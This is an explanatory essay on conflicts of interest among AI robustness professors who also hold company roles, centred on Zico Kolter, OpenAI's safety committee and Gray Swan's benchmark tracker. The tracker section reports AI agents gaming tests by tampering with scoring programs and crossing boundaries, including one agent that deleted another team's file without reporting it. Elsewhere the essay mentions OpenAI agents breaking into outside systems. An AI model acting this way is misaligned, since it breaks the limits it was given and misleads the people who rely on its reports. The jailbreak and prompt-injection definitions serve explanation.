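# Conflicts of interest among AI robustness researchers who hold both university and AI company roles

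## The kinds of tie and what makes them a conflict of interest

Robustness research is the study of how AI models fail under deliberate attack and how to defend them. Universities produce much of it, and many of the professors who lead the work also have a tie to an AI developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta that trains and sells leading AI models. A tie can be a job, a board seat, consulting, shares, a grant or free access to a model. Some professors have a dual affiliation, which means they hold a university post and a company post at the same time. These researchers look for weaknesses in products that the same companies sell, so people in and around the field disagree about whether they should have such ties. Some want the roles kept separate, some think science and safety gain from people who work on both sides, and others take a middle position and accept ties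 within declared limits.

### What robustness research measures

The field took shape in the 2010s around image recognition, when researchers found that changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice could make a model misread it. Chatbots brought attacks written in ordinary language. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a poison. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them as though they came from its user.

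Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack makes a model do what it should refuse to do. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers to 20 of 200 requests that a model should refuse. The rate is 10%. If the team instead allows ten tries at each request and counts a success when any of them works, the rate for the same model would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming each try has an independent 10% chance of working. Researchers also choose which models to attack and how strictly to judge the answers. These choices are legitimate, and papers normally report them, but they require judgement, which a conflict of interest could affect.

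A model's measured attack success rate can affect its developer's income. Businesses let these models read mail, handle customer records and run code, and a published attack that works can cost the developer sales or bring in a regulator. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (June 2026) linked the labs' growing investment in securing AI agents to scrutiny of which models the White House might pull from the market. Axios also obtained an internal Meta memo arguing that, with products going to billions of people, "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational". A sales team can use a low attack success rate from a respected professor's test, or a high one for a rival's model. Developers also have a legitimate reason to work with these professors, because someone who can break a model can often help fix it.

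### Conflict of interest, conflict of commitment and misconduct

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from the US Institute of Medicine, which in 2009 described it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that someone's professional judgement or conduct in a matter of primary interest "will be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (reproduced in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*). Primary interests are those the profession exists to serve. For medicine, the Institute named the integrity of research, the welfare of patients and the quality of medical education. The secondary interests it listed include financial gain, but also professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues.

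In robustness research, the primary interests would be something like accurate knowledge of how models fail, the safety of the people who use them, and the proper training of students. A salary from a developer is a secondary interest, as is the fame that comes from breaking a well-known model, so even a professor with no company tie has secondary interests. The chapter on principles in the National Academies report locates the problem in the "undue pursuit" of secondary interests. The ordinary desire for money or a reputation becomes a problem when it gets more weight in a professional decision than it should.

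A conflict of interest is a risk, so it exists whether or not the secondary interest actually sways anyone, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* explains. A professor who owns shares in a developer and runs a flawless test of its model has a conflict of interest but has done nothing wrong. Research misconduct, by contrast, is an act, which US federal rules limit to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Pointing out a tie is therefore not an accusation, and honest results do not show that there was no conflict.

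A conflict of commitment, which often accompanies a conflict of interest, arises when outside work competes with university duties for a professor's time or loyalty. In *"No more than one day per week" seems simple enough*, Samsa (2020) defines a conflict of interest as the effect of a single relationship on a single action, and a conflict of commitment as the combined effect of all a professor's relationships on the ability to do the university job. A professor who spends four days a week working for a tractor company has a serious conflict of commitment but no conflict of interest when writing papers on jailbreaks. One who gives OpenAI an hour of paid advice a month would have a conflict of interest on those papers but no serious conflict of commitment. Samsa counts money as well as hours, however, because a large enough payment may create a dual loyalty even when the work takes little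 time.

### Part-time employment

A part-time job at an AI company gives a professor a salary, often shares, and things that few universities can supply: unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, and colleagues who know how the product works. The professor usually signs much the same contract as other staff, which commonly requires confidentiality, gives the company ownership of inventions made in the job, and lets it review papers before they go out. Before ChatGPT, many of the top corporate labs let established academics keep their university appointments at least part-time so that they could go on teaching and training graduate students, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

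The computer scientist Boaz Barak is a current example. On his website, he describes himself as a Harvard professor and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, part-time at Harvard from autumn 2025. In a short biography, he says he works on AI alignment and safety at OpenAI. He still teaches at Harvard, and in October 2026 he was posting notes from that term's course on the same subject (Barak, 2026).

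Boaz Barak's tie to OpenAI is easy to find. His Harvard directory entry, *Boaz Barak*, links to the website where he declares the OpenAI post, and he states both jobs at the top of his forum profile, also titled *Boaz Barak*. In January 2026 he posted an essay there on "Claude's Constitution", the document in which Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, sets out how its model should behave. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a tie to one developer also creates a conflict when the researcher writes about a competitor, but the incentive is to be critical rather than favorable. The conflict exists even if the essay is fair, though readers could see both affiliations before they started.

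A student could get a different idea of Nicolas Papernot's ties depending on which of his biographies they read. Papernot works on security and privacy in machine learning at the University of Toronto. The university's *Nicolas Papernot* states that he spent a year at Google DeepMind after his doctorate and "still spends some of his time" there. The page is undated but mentions a conference he co-chaired in 2024. The biography on the site of his research group, CleverHans, lists his posts at Toronto and the Vector Institute, his role in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme and a chair at the French institute Inria for 2025 to 2027, but does not mention Google. The two texts may date from different times, and a lab biography is not meant as a declaration of interests.

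### Leave of absence

A professor on leave works for the company on the same terms as any other employee, usually full-time, while the university keeps the professor's post open. The professor normally keeps the university title and often continues to supervise doctoral students, so the university's name can still appear on papers the professor writes while paid by the company.

Aleksander Mądry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose group did well-known work on training models to resist attacks, took this route to OpenAI. He was head of preparedness, a senior safety post, and later moved to a role on AI reasoning. His case also shows that a notice can become outdated. In August 2026 his MIT page still listed him as on leave at OpenAI, but AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, relaying The Verge, reports that he has announced his departure to start a venture on the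 economics of AI.

A leave can also be part-time. Ninghui Li writes on his Purdue University page (*Ninghui Li*) that he joined Perplexity, an AI search company, on a part-time research leave in February 2026 and directs its new Secure Intelligence Institute. He remains a professor and associate head of his department. This is a good declaration because it gives the employer, the start date, the kind of leave and the job.

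Professors who take leave to work at AI companies may be becoming less likely to return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who go to AI labs on leave to stay there, according to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that researchers publish an average of 65% fewer papers a year after moving permanently from academia to industry, and that they earn 63% more than similar researchers who change jobs within academia. A professor on leave may therefore be considering a large and lasting raise while still officially a university scientist. The prospect of that raise is also a secondary interest, but it doesn't appear in a paper's affiliation line.

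### A professor's status during a move

Bo Li of the University of Illinois, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, founded Virtue AI, which sells tools that companies use to find weaknesses in their own AI systems by attacking them, and to block attacks as they happen. On June 25, 2026, Axios reported, citing an internal Meta post, that all three professors were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. Neither side disclosed the terms. For some months after the move, it was hard to tell from outside what their university posts still involved.

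In a July article about professors leaving their universities, 张 wrote that Li and Koyejo had joined Meta that month, but that it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or take full leave. Koyejo's Stanford page, *Sanmi Koyejo*, listed him that month as an assistant professor and did not mention Meta. In August, the website of his group, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, listed him as principal investigator, above many postdocs and doctoral students. On August 27, TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026) described him in the present tense as a co-founder of Virtue AI, a Meta hire and the director of the Stanford lab.

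All of this may have been accurate at once. But someone reading a new paper from the Stanford group that August could not have told whether its senior author was working part-time for Meta, on full leave from Stanford, or still doing nearly all his Stanford duties. The reader therefore could not have known whether Meta had any right to see the paper first.

Gold (2026) reported on October 2, in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed the decision to clashing work styles. The next day, 전 (2026) noted in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* that the three founders were among the June hires. Stone spoke of the arrangement as a whole, so his statement does not establish whether each founder was let go. A web page last updated in May would unintentionally omit both the hiring and its end.

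### Board seats and consulting

Directors receive fees or shares, or sometimes serve unpaid, and learn things about the company that few employees know. In return, they owe the organisation they govern a legal duty of loyalty, which binds them more strongly than an ordinary contract would, and must keep what they learn in the boardroom confidential. A board seat is also one of the most visible ties, since companies announce their directors by name, as OpenAI did when it appointed Zico Kolter, a robustness professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in August 2024.

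Consulting is close to the other extreme. The company pays by the hour or the day, or grants shares to a member of an advisory board, and the professor gives advice, tests a system or reviews a plan. The contract is often privately agreed between the professor and the company. It typically includes a confidentiality clause and gives the company ownership of whatever the professor invents during the work, which can be awkward when the professor is also supervising students on the same problem. The university may know about the arrangement because the professor has to report it. Readers usually will not, because consultants keep their university affiliation on every paper and there is no public register of consultants. Readers would learn of the work only from the professor's competing interest statement, the passage in a paper where authors declare ties that could be thought to affect it.

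### Money for research and for students

Companies pay for university research in two main ways, which differ in what the company can demand. In sponsored research, the company and the university sign a contract for a stated project. The company covers students' pay, equipment and overheads, and expects reports. It usually gets a limited period, often a month or two, to read a paper before submission, so that it can remove its confidential information and file for patents. The university usually owns the inventions and offers the sponsor the first chance to license them. Universities generally refuse to let a sponsor veto publication, but a two-month delay matters in a field where a model may be out of date by then. Readers can normally find the sponsor in the acknowledgements.

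An unrestricted gift has none of these conditions. The money goes to the university for a professor's lab, and the company has no right to reports, advance copies or patents. Its only control is over whether to give again. Many of the research awards that technology companies give professors work this way, and universities list them among prizes. University of Illinois' *Bo Li* lists an Amazon Research Award (2020), a Facebook Research Award (2021) and a Google Faculty Research Award (2022) under honours, next to recognitions for teaching and a best paper award. Schmidt Sciences' *Bo Li* adds Intel, Microsoft Research, eBay and IBM. These awards are public honours, but they are also ties to several firms whose models a security researcher might test. With that many donors, no single one is likely to matter much.

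Fellowships and internships can tie a professor to a company through the professor's students. A company fellowship pays a doctoral student's fees and living costs for a year or more, usually with few conditions. Papernot held a Google PhD Fellowship as a student at Pennsylvania State University, according to the University of Toronto. An intern is a temporary employee, bound by the company's rules on confidentiality, inventions and publication review, and the resulting paper often carries a footnote saying that the student did the work at the company. The supervisor may receive nothing, but the Institute of Medicine lists favours to students as a secondary interest. A professor whose students hope for jobs at a developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. This is probably the most widespread tie in the field and the one that authors are least likely to think of declaring.

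### In-kind support

In-kind support is help other than money, such as free use of a model, computing time, or early access to a system before its public release. For robustness research, it can be worth more than a grant. An attack that makes 100 tries at each of 1,000 requests needs 100,000 calls to the model, even before anyone tests a defence. The developer of a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's own service, can also choose whether to switch off a filter or raise a usage limit for a trusted researcher.

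A developer may ask for nothing in exchange for model access or credits, or it may ask for a good deal. Early access normally comes with an embargo until the model's release. A developer may also want notice of a flaw, and time to fix it, before a paper appears. This is common practice in computer security and protects users too. The developer can also withdraw access. A paper may acknowledge credits only in a short line of thanks, which seldom states how much they were worth or on what terms the company gave them. A lab can therefore depend on a developer without receiving any money from it.

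### Shares and stock market listings

Most company jobs and some consulting work come with shares, and founders hold shares in their own start-ups. Unlike a salary, shares rise and fall in value with the company's performance. They also give people a reason to stay for years, because they usually vest, meaning that the company hands them over in instalments and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. The sums can be very large. Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* describes a researcher whom Meta recruited on a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion. It also describes an Anthropic scientist who left before his stock vested, so the prospect of losing shares does not always keep people from leaving.

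Stakes in start-ups are harder to assess. Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Gold noted, so its founders had a commercial interest in both developers before they joined Meta. Axios treated the Meta deal as the hiring of a team rather than a whole company, while the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 called it an acquisition in *为什么是 Virtue AI？*. An acquisition would normally pay founders for their shares, in cash or in the buyer's stock, but a hire need not. Because the terms are secret, an outsider cannot tell what financial interest the three professors have as a result of the deal.

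Shares in a private company are hard to sell and even harder to value. A stock market listing gives them a public price, which can change quickly. If the price rises from $80 to $120, the value of a professor's 5,000 shares rises from $400,000 to $600,000.

A single jailbreak paper is unlikely to move a large developer's share price enough for a researcher with equity to notice, so the incentive on any one result is weaker than the figures suggest. But the researcher still has a financial interest in how safe the public thinks the company is, over years and across many papers. Once the company is listed, the researcher can check the value of that equity daily. Listing also raises securities law issues. A researcher who learns of a serious unpublished flaw through early access and sells shares before it becomes public may be committing insider trading. Google and Meta shares have traded publicly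 for well over a decade, so researchers who hold them already face these conditions.

Divestment, which means giving up a financial stake to end a conflict, is often impractical while a company is private but becomes easier once it is listed. Shareholders may have to wait some months after the listing before they can sell, but then a professor who wants to test the company's model without a financial stake in it can sell the shares. Professors may also own a little of a listed developer through index funds in their pensions, without having chosen to, and few people would call that a conflict worth declaring.

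More professors will probably end up with large direct holdings. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, September 2026) reported that Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, saw computing power, data and the prospect of stock market listings drawing faculty to the labs. Some of those people will return to teaching and keep their shares. Their papers will then list a university but no company, and readers will have no way to find out about the shares unless they are declared.

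## A robustness professor on OpenAI's board: Zico Kolter

Zico Kolter's company roles are easier to trace than most, because he and the organisations have published them. Kolter heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. He is also a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and chairs its safety and security committee, which can hold up the release of a new model. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection against attacks on them, much the same business as Virtue AI's.

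### From attack research to a security company

Kolter worked on robustness well before chatbots. Carnegie Mellon University credits him, in *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* (2024), with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. Such a guarantee is a mathematical proof that altering an input by less than a set amount cannot change the model's answer.

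Kolter's best-known work on chatbots is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which he published with Zou, Wang and other colleagues in 2023, a year before he joined OpenAI's board. They developed jailbreaks on freely downloadable models and found that the same jailbreaks could also work on OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, and on its main rivals, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. His later choice of targets can be compared with the targets in this paper, although a single paper is limited evidence of how he chose them before he joined the board.

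Gray Swan was operating publicly by July 2024. Its *Latest News* page lists nanoGCG, a free program that runs the attack algorithm from the 2023 paper. That July, when its adviser Dan Hendrycks gave up a stake in the company, Gray Swan (2024) said it wanted to build products "useful to all AI developers". Those developers would include OpenAI, whose board Kolter joined two weeks later.

### The appointment

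OpenAI (2024) announced on August 8 that Kolter was joining its board and its safety committee. The announcement listed two of his other company posts: chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan. Carnegie Mellon's notice gave the same titles. Kolter's biography also calls him a co-founder of Gray Swan, but neither announcement did. The difference matters because a founder normally owns part of the company, while an adviser may work for a fee.

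OpenAI said it appointed Kolter for his expertise. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said Kolter added "deep technical understanding and perspective in AI safety and robustness". Kolter said he looked forward to sharing his expertise to help guide OpenAI's work. There is a real argument for appointing a specialist, although companies and new directors routinely make statements like these. A board without one has to rely on managers to explain what a safety test means, and someone who has spent years finding ways to make models fail is more likely to notice what a test has missed.

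*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press profile, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, who thought Kolter had the right background and seemed "a good choice to be running this". Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him at his home during its legal fight with Elon Musk. His cautious optimism depended on whether the committee could hire staff and "play a robust role", and he said OpenAI's safety commitments might turn out to be just words on paper.

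### What the safety committee can do

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, according to its 2024 tax filing. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member when Kolter joined. By September 2024 Altman had left and Kolter chaired the committee, whose other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The Verge pointed out that all four also sat on OpenAI's full board, so it was unclear how independent the committee was.

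Descriptions of the committee's powers vary. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. O'Brien wrote that it could halt releases, but Kolter told him it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". In September 2026, Сизов wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models. Some of these differences may be loose wording, but a committee that can only request a delay is much weaker than one that can impose it.

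The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to allow this. OpenAI promised that safety decisions would come before financial ones. The California agreement names only Kolter and the attorney general. It keeps Kolter off the company's board but lets him attend all its meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about safety.

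Kolter has some distance from OpenAI's business that his colleagues on the foundation's board lack. In January 2026 the nonprofit and the company shared all but one of their directors, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Kolter was the exception, and Inside Philanthropy describes him as the only foundation director without a vote on the company's board. But the foundation's roughly $130 billion in assets consist mostly of its stake in OpenAI. Even a director who owns no shares therefore governs an organisation that gets richer as the company does, and a delayed release could cost the foundation money.

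Outsiders cannot tell how the committee has used its powers. When O'Brien asked whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Сизов noted that Kolter had made no public comment on a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. Such silence is normal for a director and is as consistent with firm decisions as with weak ones.

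Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do with the committee while its decisions stay secret.

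### Posts, pay and shares in December 2026

Kolter probably still holds all four of his posts, though the latest evidence for each has a different date. TechCrunch interviewed him as Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist in early December 2026, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian translation. Сизов described him as chair of OpenAI's committee in September. Inside Philanthropy's profile, online in August, described him as head of the Carnegie Mellon department. The Bosch post is the least certain because the latest evidence for it is the biography he had online in January.

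His pay from OpenAI is public for 2024 only. ProPublica, which republishes the tax returns of US nonprofits, lists three amounts for him: $0, $53,494 and $0. On the standard form, these columns are for pay from the nonprofit itself, pay from related organisations and other compensation, so the money probably came from one of OpenAI's companies. Grantable, which also draws on the filings, likewise shows no pay from the nonprofit and lists five hours of work there, presumably per week. He joined on August 8, so if OpenAI paid him the $53,494 evenly over the remaining 146 days of the year, his annual rate was about $134,000. His pay may be different now, because his position changed with the reorganisation.

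It is less clear whether he owns shares in OpenAI. The two notices of his appointment and his own biography don't mention any, and the tax listing covers only pay. Inside Philanthropy calls him an independent director, but that label alone doesn't rule out a shareholding. None of these documents gives the size of his stake in Gray Swan.

The notices from OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon also do not set out any terms of recusal, meaning the studies or decisions Kolter would stay out of. Private terms may well exist, since boards usually have conflict of interest policies and Carnegie Mellon has its own rules on outside work. But readers of his papers or of Gray Swan's test results cannot take private terms into account.

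### Where the roles could conflict

Kolter could have a conflict of interest as a scientist, as a director and as the co-founder of a company, and each conflict would need a different remedy.

When Kolter studies a chatbot at Carnegie Mellon, he has a conflict of interest whether OpenAI developed it or competes with the company that did. Medicine has rules for both situations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which count a tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with the one under review. Members of their guideline panels with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

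A statement in the paper would tell readers about Kolter's board seat but would not deal with what he learns in the boardroom. For example, the committee might hear about an unpublished weakness in a new model a week before a doctoral student, who knows nothing of this, proposes to study it. Kolter may be using OpenAI's confidential information if he encourages the student, or protecting OpenAI if he discourages the student. A colleague could take over the project, but Kolter might not be free to explain why.

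As a director, Kolter has to decide whether the evidence that a model is safe is good enough, and some of that evidence may come from his own company, Gray Swan. OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. In its announcement of a $40 million funding round, Gray Swan says that 11 recent system cards cite it, including some of OpenAI's. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks.) As the committee's chair, Kolter could therefore have to weigh Gray Swan's results, or could ask for more of the kind of testing it sells. There is no public evidence that he has steered work to the company. Recusal would be awkward, because the committee would lose its specialist in attacks when it was discussing them.

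Gray Swan needs the trust of OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic and Meta also cite its work in their system cards, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic sponsored a contest to break AI agents that Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Testers sometimes work with models before release, so a competitor could reasonably ask whether anything Gray Swan learns might reach a director of OpenAI. These companies have worked with Gray Swan anyway, which suggests that they were satisfied with the answer or thought the testing was worth the risk.

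I would be wrong to assume that Gray Swan's commercial interest always favours OpenAI.

It sells to several developers and would not want to offend any of them, but a security company also gains customers when models in general look weak.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public scoreboard covering 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, that the company's own researchers write and run. An OpenAI model came first in the most widely reported test, which measures reward hacking, or cheating by an AI agent to get credit for a task. That test involves no attacker, so it isn't strictly a robustness test, but other parts of the tracker are.

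*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

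OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and one that cheated in every run of that scenario would score 4%. Adding or dropping a single scenario could therefore close most of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The uncertainty is also large, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok's score is equivalent to cheating in every run of more than 12 scenarios, so no small change to the test would bring it level with OpenAI's.

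OpenAI does not lead every test on the tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on the prompt injection test, which measures how often attackers get through at least once in 15 attempts. Their rates were 2.3% and 2.5%. A model from Nvidia had the worst rate, 94.3%, even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks.

The tracker's front page does not mention Kolter or OpenAI's board. It links to an independence policy, so readers would have to follow the link to find any declaration there. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict of interest policy, and that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. TechCrunch's story, in InternetUA's translation, adds that the company keeps editorial control over the results. Both articles report that an OpenAI model won and quote Kolter as a co-founder of Gray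 Swan, but neither mentions his role at OpenAI, where he chairs the safety committee.

The front page does not list Gray Swan's customers either. The system cards show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have used its work, but not what each paid. A changelog entry for December 2 records a "Meta credit" on the reward hacking test. It also adds prompt injection results for a version of Nvidia's model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which Gray Swan appears to have fitted with its own protection. If so, the company is grading its own product, which is a more direct conflict than Kolter's board seat.

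Current rules for independent testers might not cover Kolter's board seat. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has published minimum conditions called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman criticises its question about whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". For the tracker, the answer would depend on whether a director of the OpenAI Foundation counts as working for OpenAI, and on whether Kolter took part in the tests or only spoke to the press about them.

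The link to OpenAI does not show that the results are biased. To rule bias out, a reader would need to know who chose the 25 scenarios, whether they chose them before seeing any scores, and whether Gray Swan dropped any. It would also help to know what part Kolter played, whether model names were hidden from the people or programs judging the runs, and whether any developer had bought private tests that resembled the public ones. Signs of bias would include discarded scenarios in which OpenAI's models did badly, or a similar test by an unconnected group that ranked them much lower.

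Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This is a good reason, but the privacy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. They can still check whether OpenAI's lead depends on one or two environments, because Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment. Gray Swan's public contests offer another partial check. Participants do not know the names of the models they attack, so they cannot favour OpenAI on purpose, although Gray Swan still runs the contests. In the November 2026 contest, the hardest model to break was also one of OpenAI's, GPT-6.1 Terra, against which 0.3% of attempts succeeded.

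## The case for keeping university and company roles apart

Outsiders can check some of Gray Swan's results, but nobody can observe what Kolter, or any other professor, would have studied without a company post. People who want to keep university and company roles apart see this as a reason for professors to avoid such posts altogether, since checks and declarations cover only work already done. They developed this argument mainly for AI research in general, AI ethics and social media, so applying it to robustness research takes some inference.

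### "You Cannot Serve Two Masters"

In 2018, Facebook was promoting dual affiliation as a model for AI research and had hired at least a dozen researchers this way. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, was also a professor at New York University and spent 80% of his time at Facebook. That year, Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht attacked the model in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", written with David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, two other computer science professors. According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, the three argued that dual affiliation harms students and holds back both research and innovation.

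Dual roles harm students partly by leaving professors less time for them. Suppose a professor works 50 hours a week, spends 80% of them at the company and supervises eight doctoral students. That leaves ten hours for the university. If teaching one course takes six of those, each doctoral student gets half an hour a week. A researcher told The Next Web (2019) that time in industry left fewer faculty to teach classes, although she also saw benefits in part-time company work.

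Dual roles could also make it harder for students in robustness research to pursue some findings. A student who finds a serious flaw in a model from the supervisor's company needs the supervisor to back a paper that the company may dislike. The supervisor might do so gladly, but the student has to guess, and might pick a different topic without raising the matter.

Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington described the hiring of top faculty as a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains by recruiting a professor, but together the companies hire away the people who would have trained their future staff.

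The argument about research concerns who chooses the questions. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that a university might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network's own lab might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. Jitendra Malik, who was working at Facebook while advising students at Berkeley, said the company's researchers set their own agendas and could publish unflattering results. Both could be right, since people who are free to choose may still drift towards questions their colleagues care about. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) found such a drift among researchers with dual affiliations, along with a rise in citations.

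Universities also supply governments with advisers. In *Without Promoting Conflicts Of Interest?*, the science policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky argued that society needs an independent academic sector because professors sit on so many public advisory committees and risk panels. A government that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe enough for schools needs someone who understands how chatbots can be attacked and doesn't work for a company that sells them. One professor with a conflict can step aside for a colleague, but if most specialists have company posts, there may be no colleague without a conflict.

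The critics disagreed about how much separation they wanted. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested that professors split their time evenly instead of 80-20. Every critic Axios interviewed thought it would be even better for companies to fund more university research through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants, which would provide company money without making professors company employees.

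### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) treat the money itself as a source of influence. The grey hoodie stands for computer scientists, and the title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

In 1954, after press reports had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate closely with the people responsible for public health. They also set up a body to fund independent research, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking.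 The people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. They funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. The companies' motives became public only when lawsuits forced them to release internal documents.

Abdalla and Abdalla took four purposes of tobacco funding from this history and looked for similar conduct by large technology companies under each. The purposes were to look socially responsible, influence what universities do, influence what individual scientists study, and find sympathetic academics whom the industry could use. Some of the parallels are close. For example, leaked documents showed Google telling its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects. Others are looser, such as the finding that nearly every ethics workshop from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference,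 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation. Starting from a list of tobacco tactics is a good way to find resemblances, but it doesn't test whether the similar conduct has the same cause.

### Counts at four universities

The best-known part of the study is a count of company links among computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla read the web pages and CVs of all tenured and tenure-track research faculty. They defined direct funding as a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their broader count of financial links also included company support for a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and any past or present work for one of the companies, including consulting and internships.

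| Faculty and type of link | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| All computer science, any financial link | 125 | 23 | 119 |
| AI, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| AI ethics, any financial link | 32 | 1 | 16 |

Among professors whose funding was known, 77 of 149 (52%) had received direct company funding, and 125 of 148 (84%) had some financial link. The shares among all 267 professors could be quite different, because direct funding was unknown for 118 of them. If none of those 118 had direct funding, the share would be 29%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. The same calculation for any financial link gives a range of 47% to 91%.

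The true figures are probably below 52% and 84%. A single Google award on a sparse web page is enough to count a professor as a "yes", but a professor counts as a "no" only if the page seems complete. Professors with sparse pages and no visible company link are therefore counted as unknown, which raises the share of "yes" answers among the rest. Some error also lowers the figures, because Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete, and a professor may not have listed every award.

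Abdalla and Abdalla were most concerned about AI ethics, where 32 of the 33 professors with known histories had a financial link to a company. But direct funding was as common among AI faculty in general (48 of 83, or 58%) as among those who had published on ethics (19 of 33, also 58%). The counts show that company money was common throughout the field by 2020, but give no sign that companies singled out the people most likely to criticise them. Robustness researchers were not counted separately, so the closest figure is the one for AI faculty. The data also exclude Anthropic, which did not yet exist when they were gathered.

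### Influence without intent

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies can influence academic research without anyone intending it. They do not accuse these professors of dishonesty. They think most academic work comes from well-intentioned, skilled people, and they say they cannot prove that the companies mean to influence universities. But professors have to raise money, so they propose projects that a funder is likely to support, and a company that gives out enough grants helps decide what the field studies. Repeated contact with a company's way of seeing a problem can have a similar effect.

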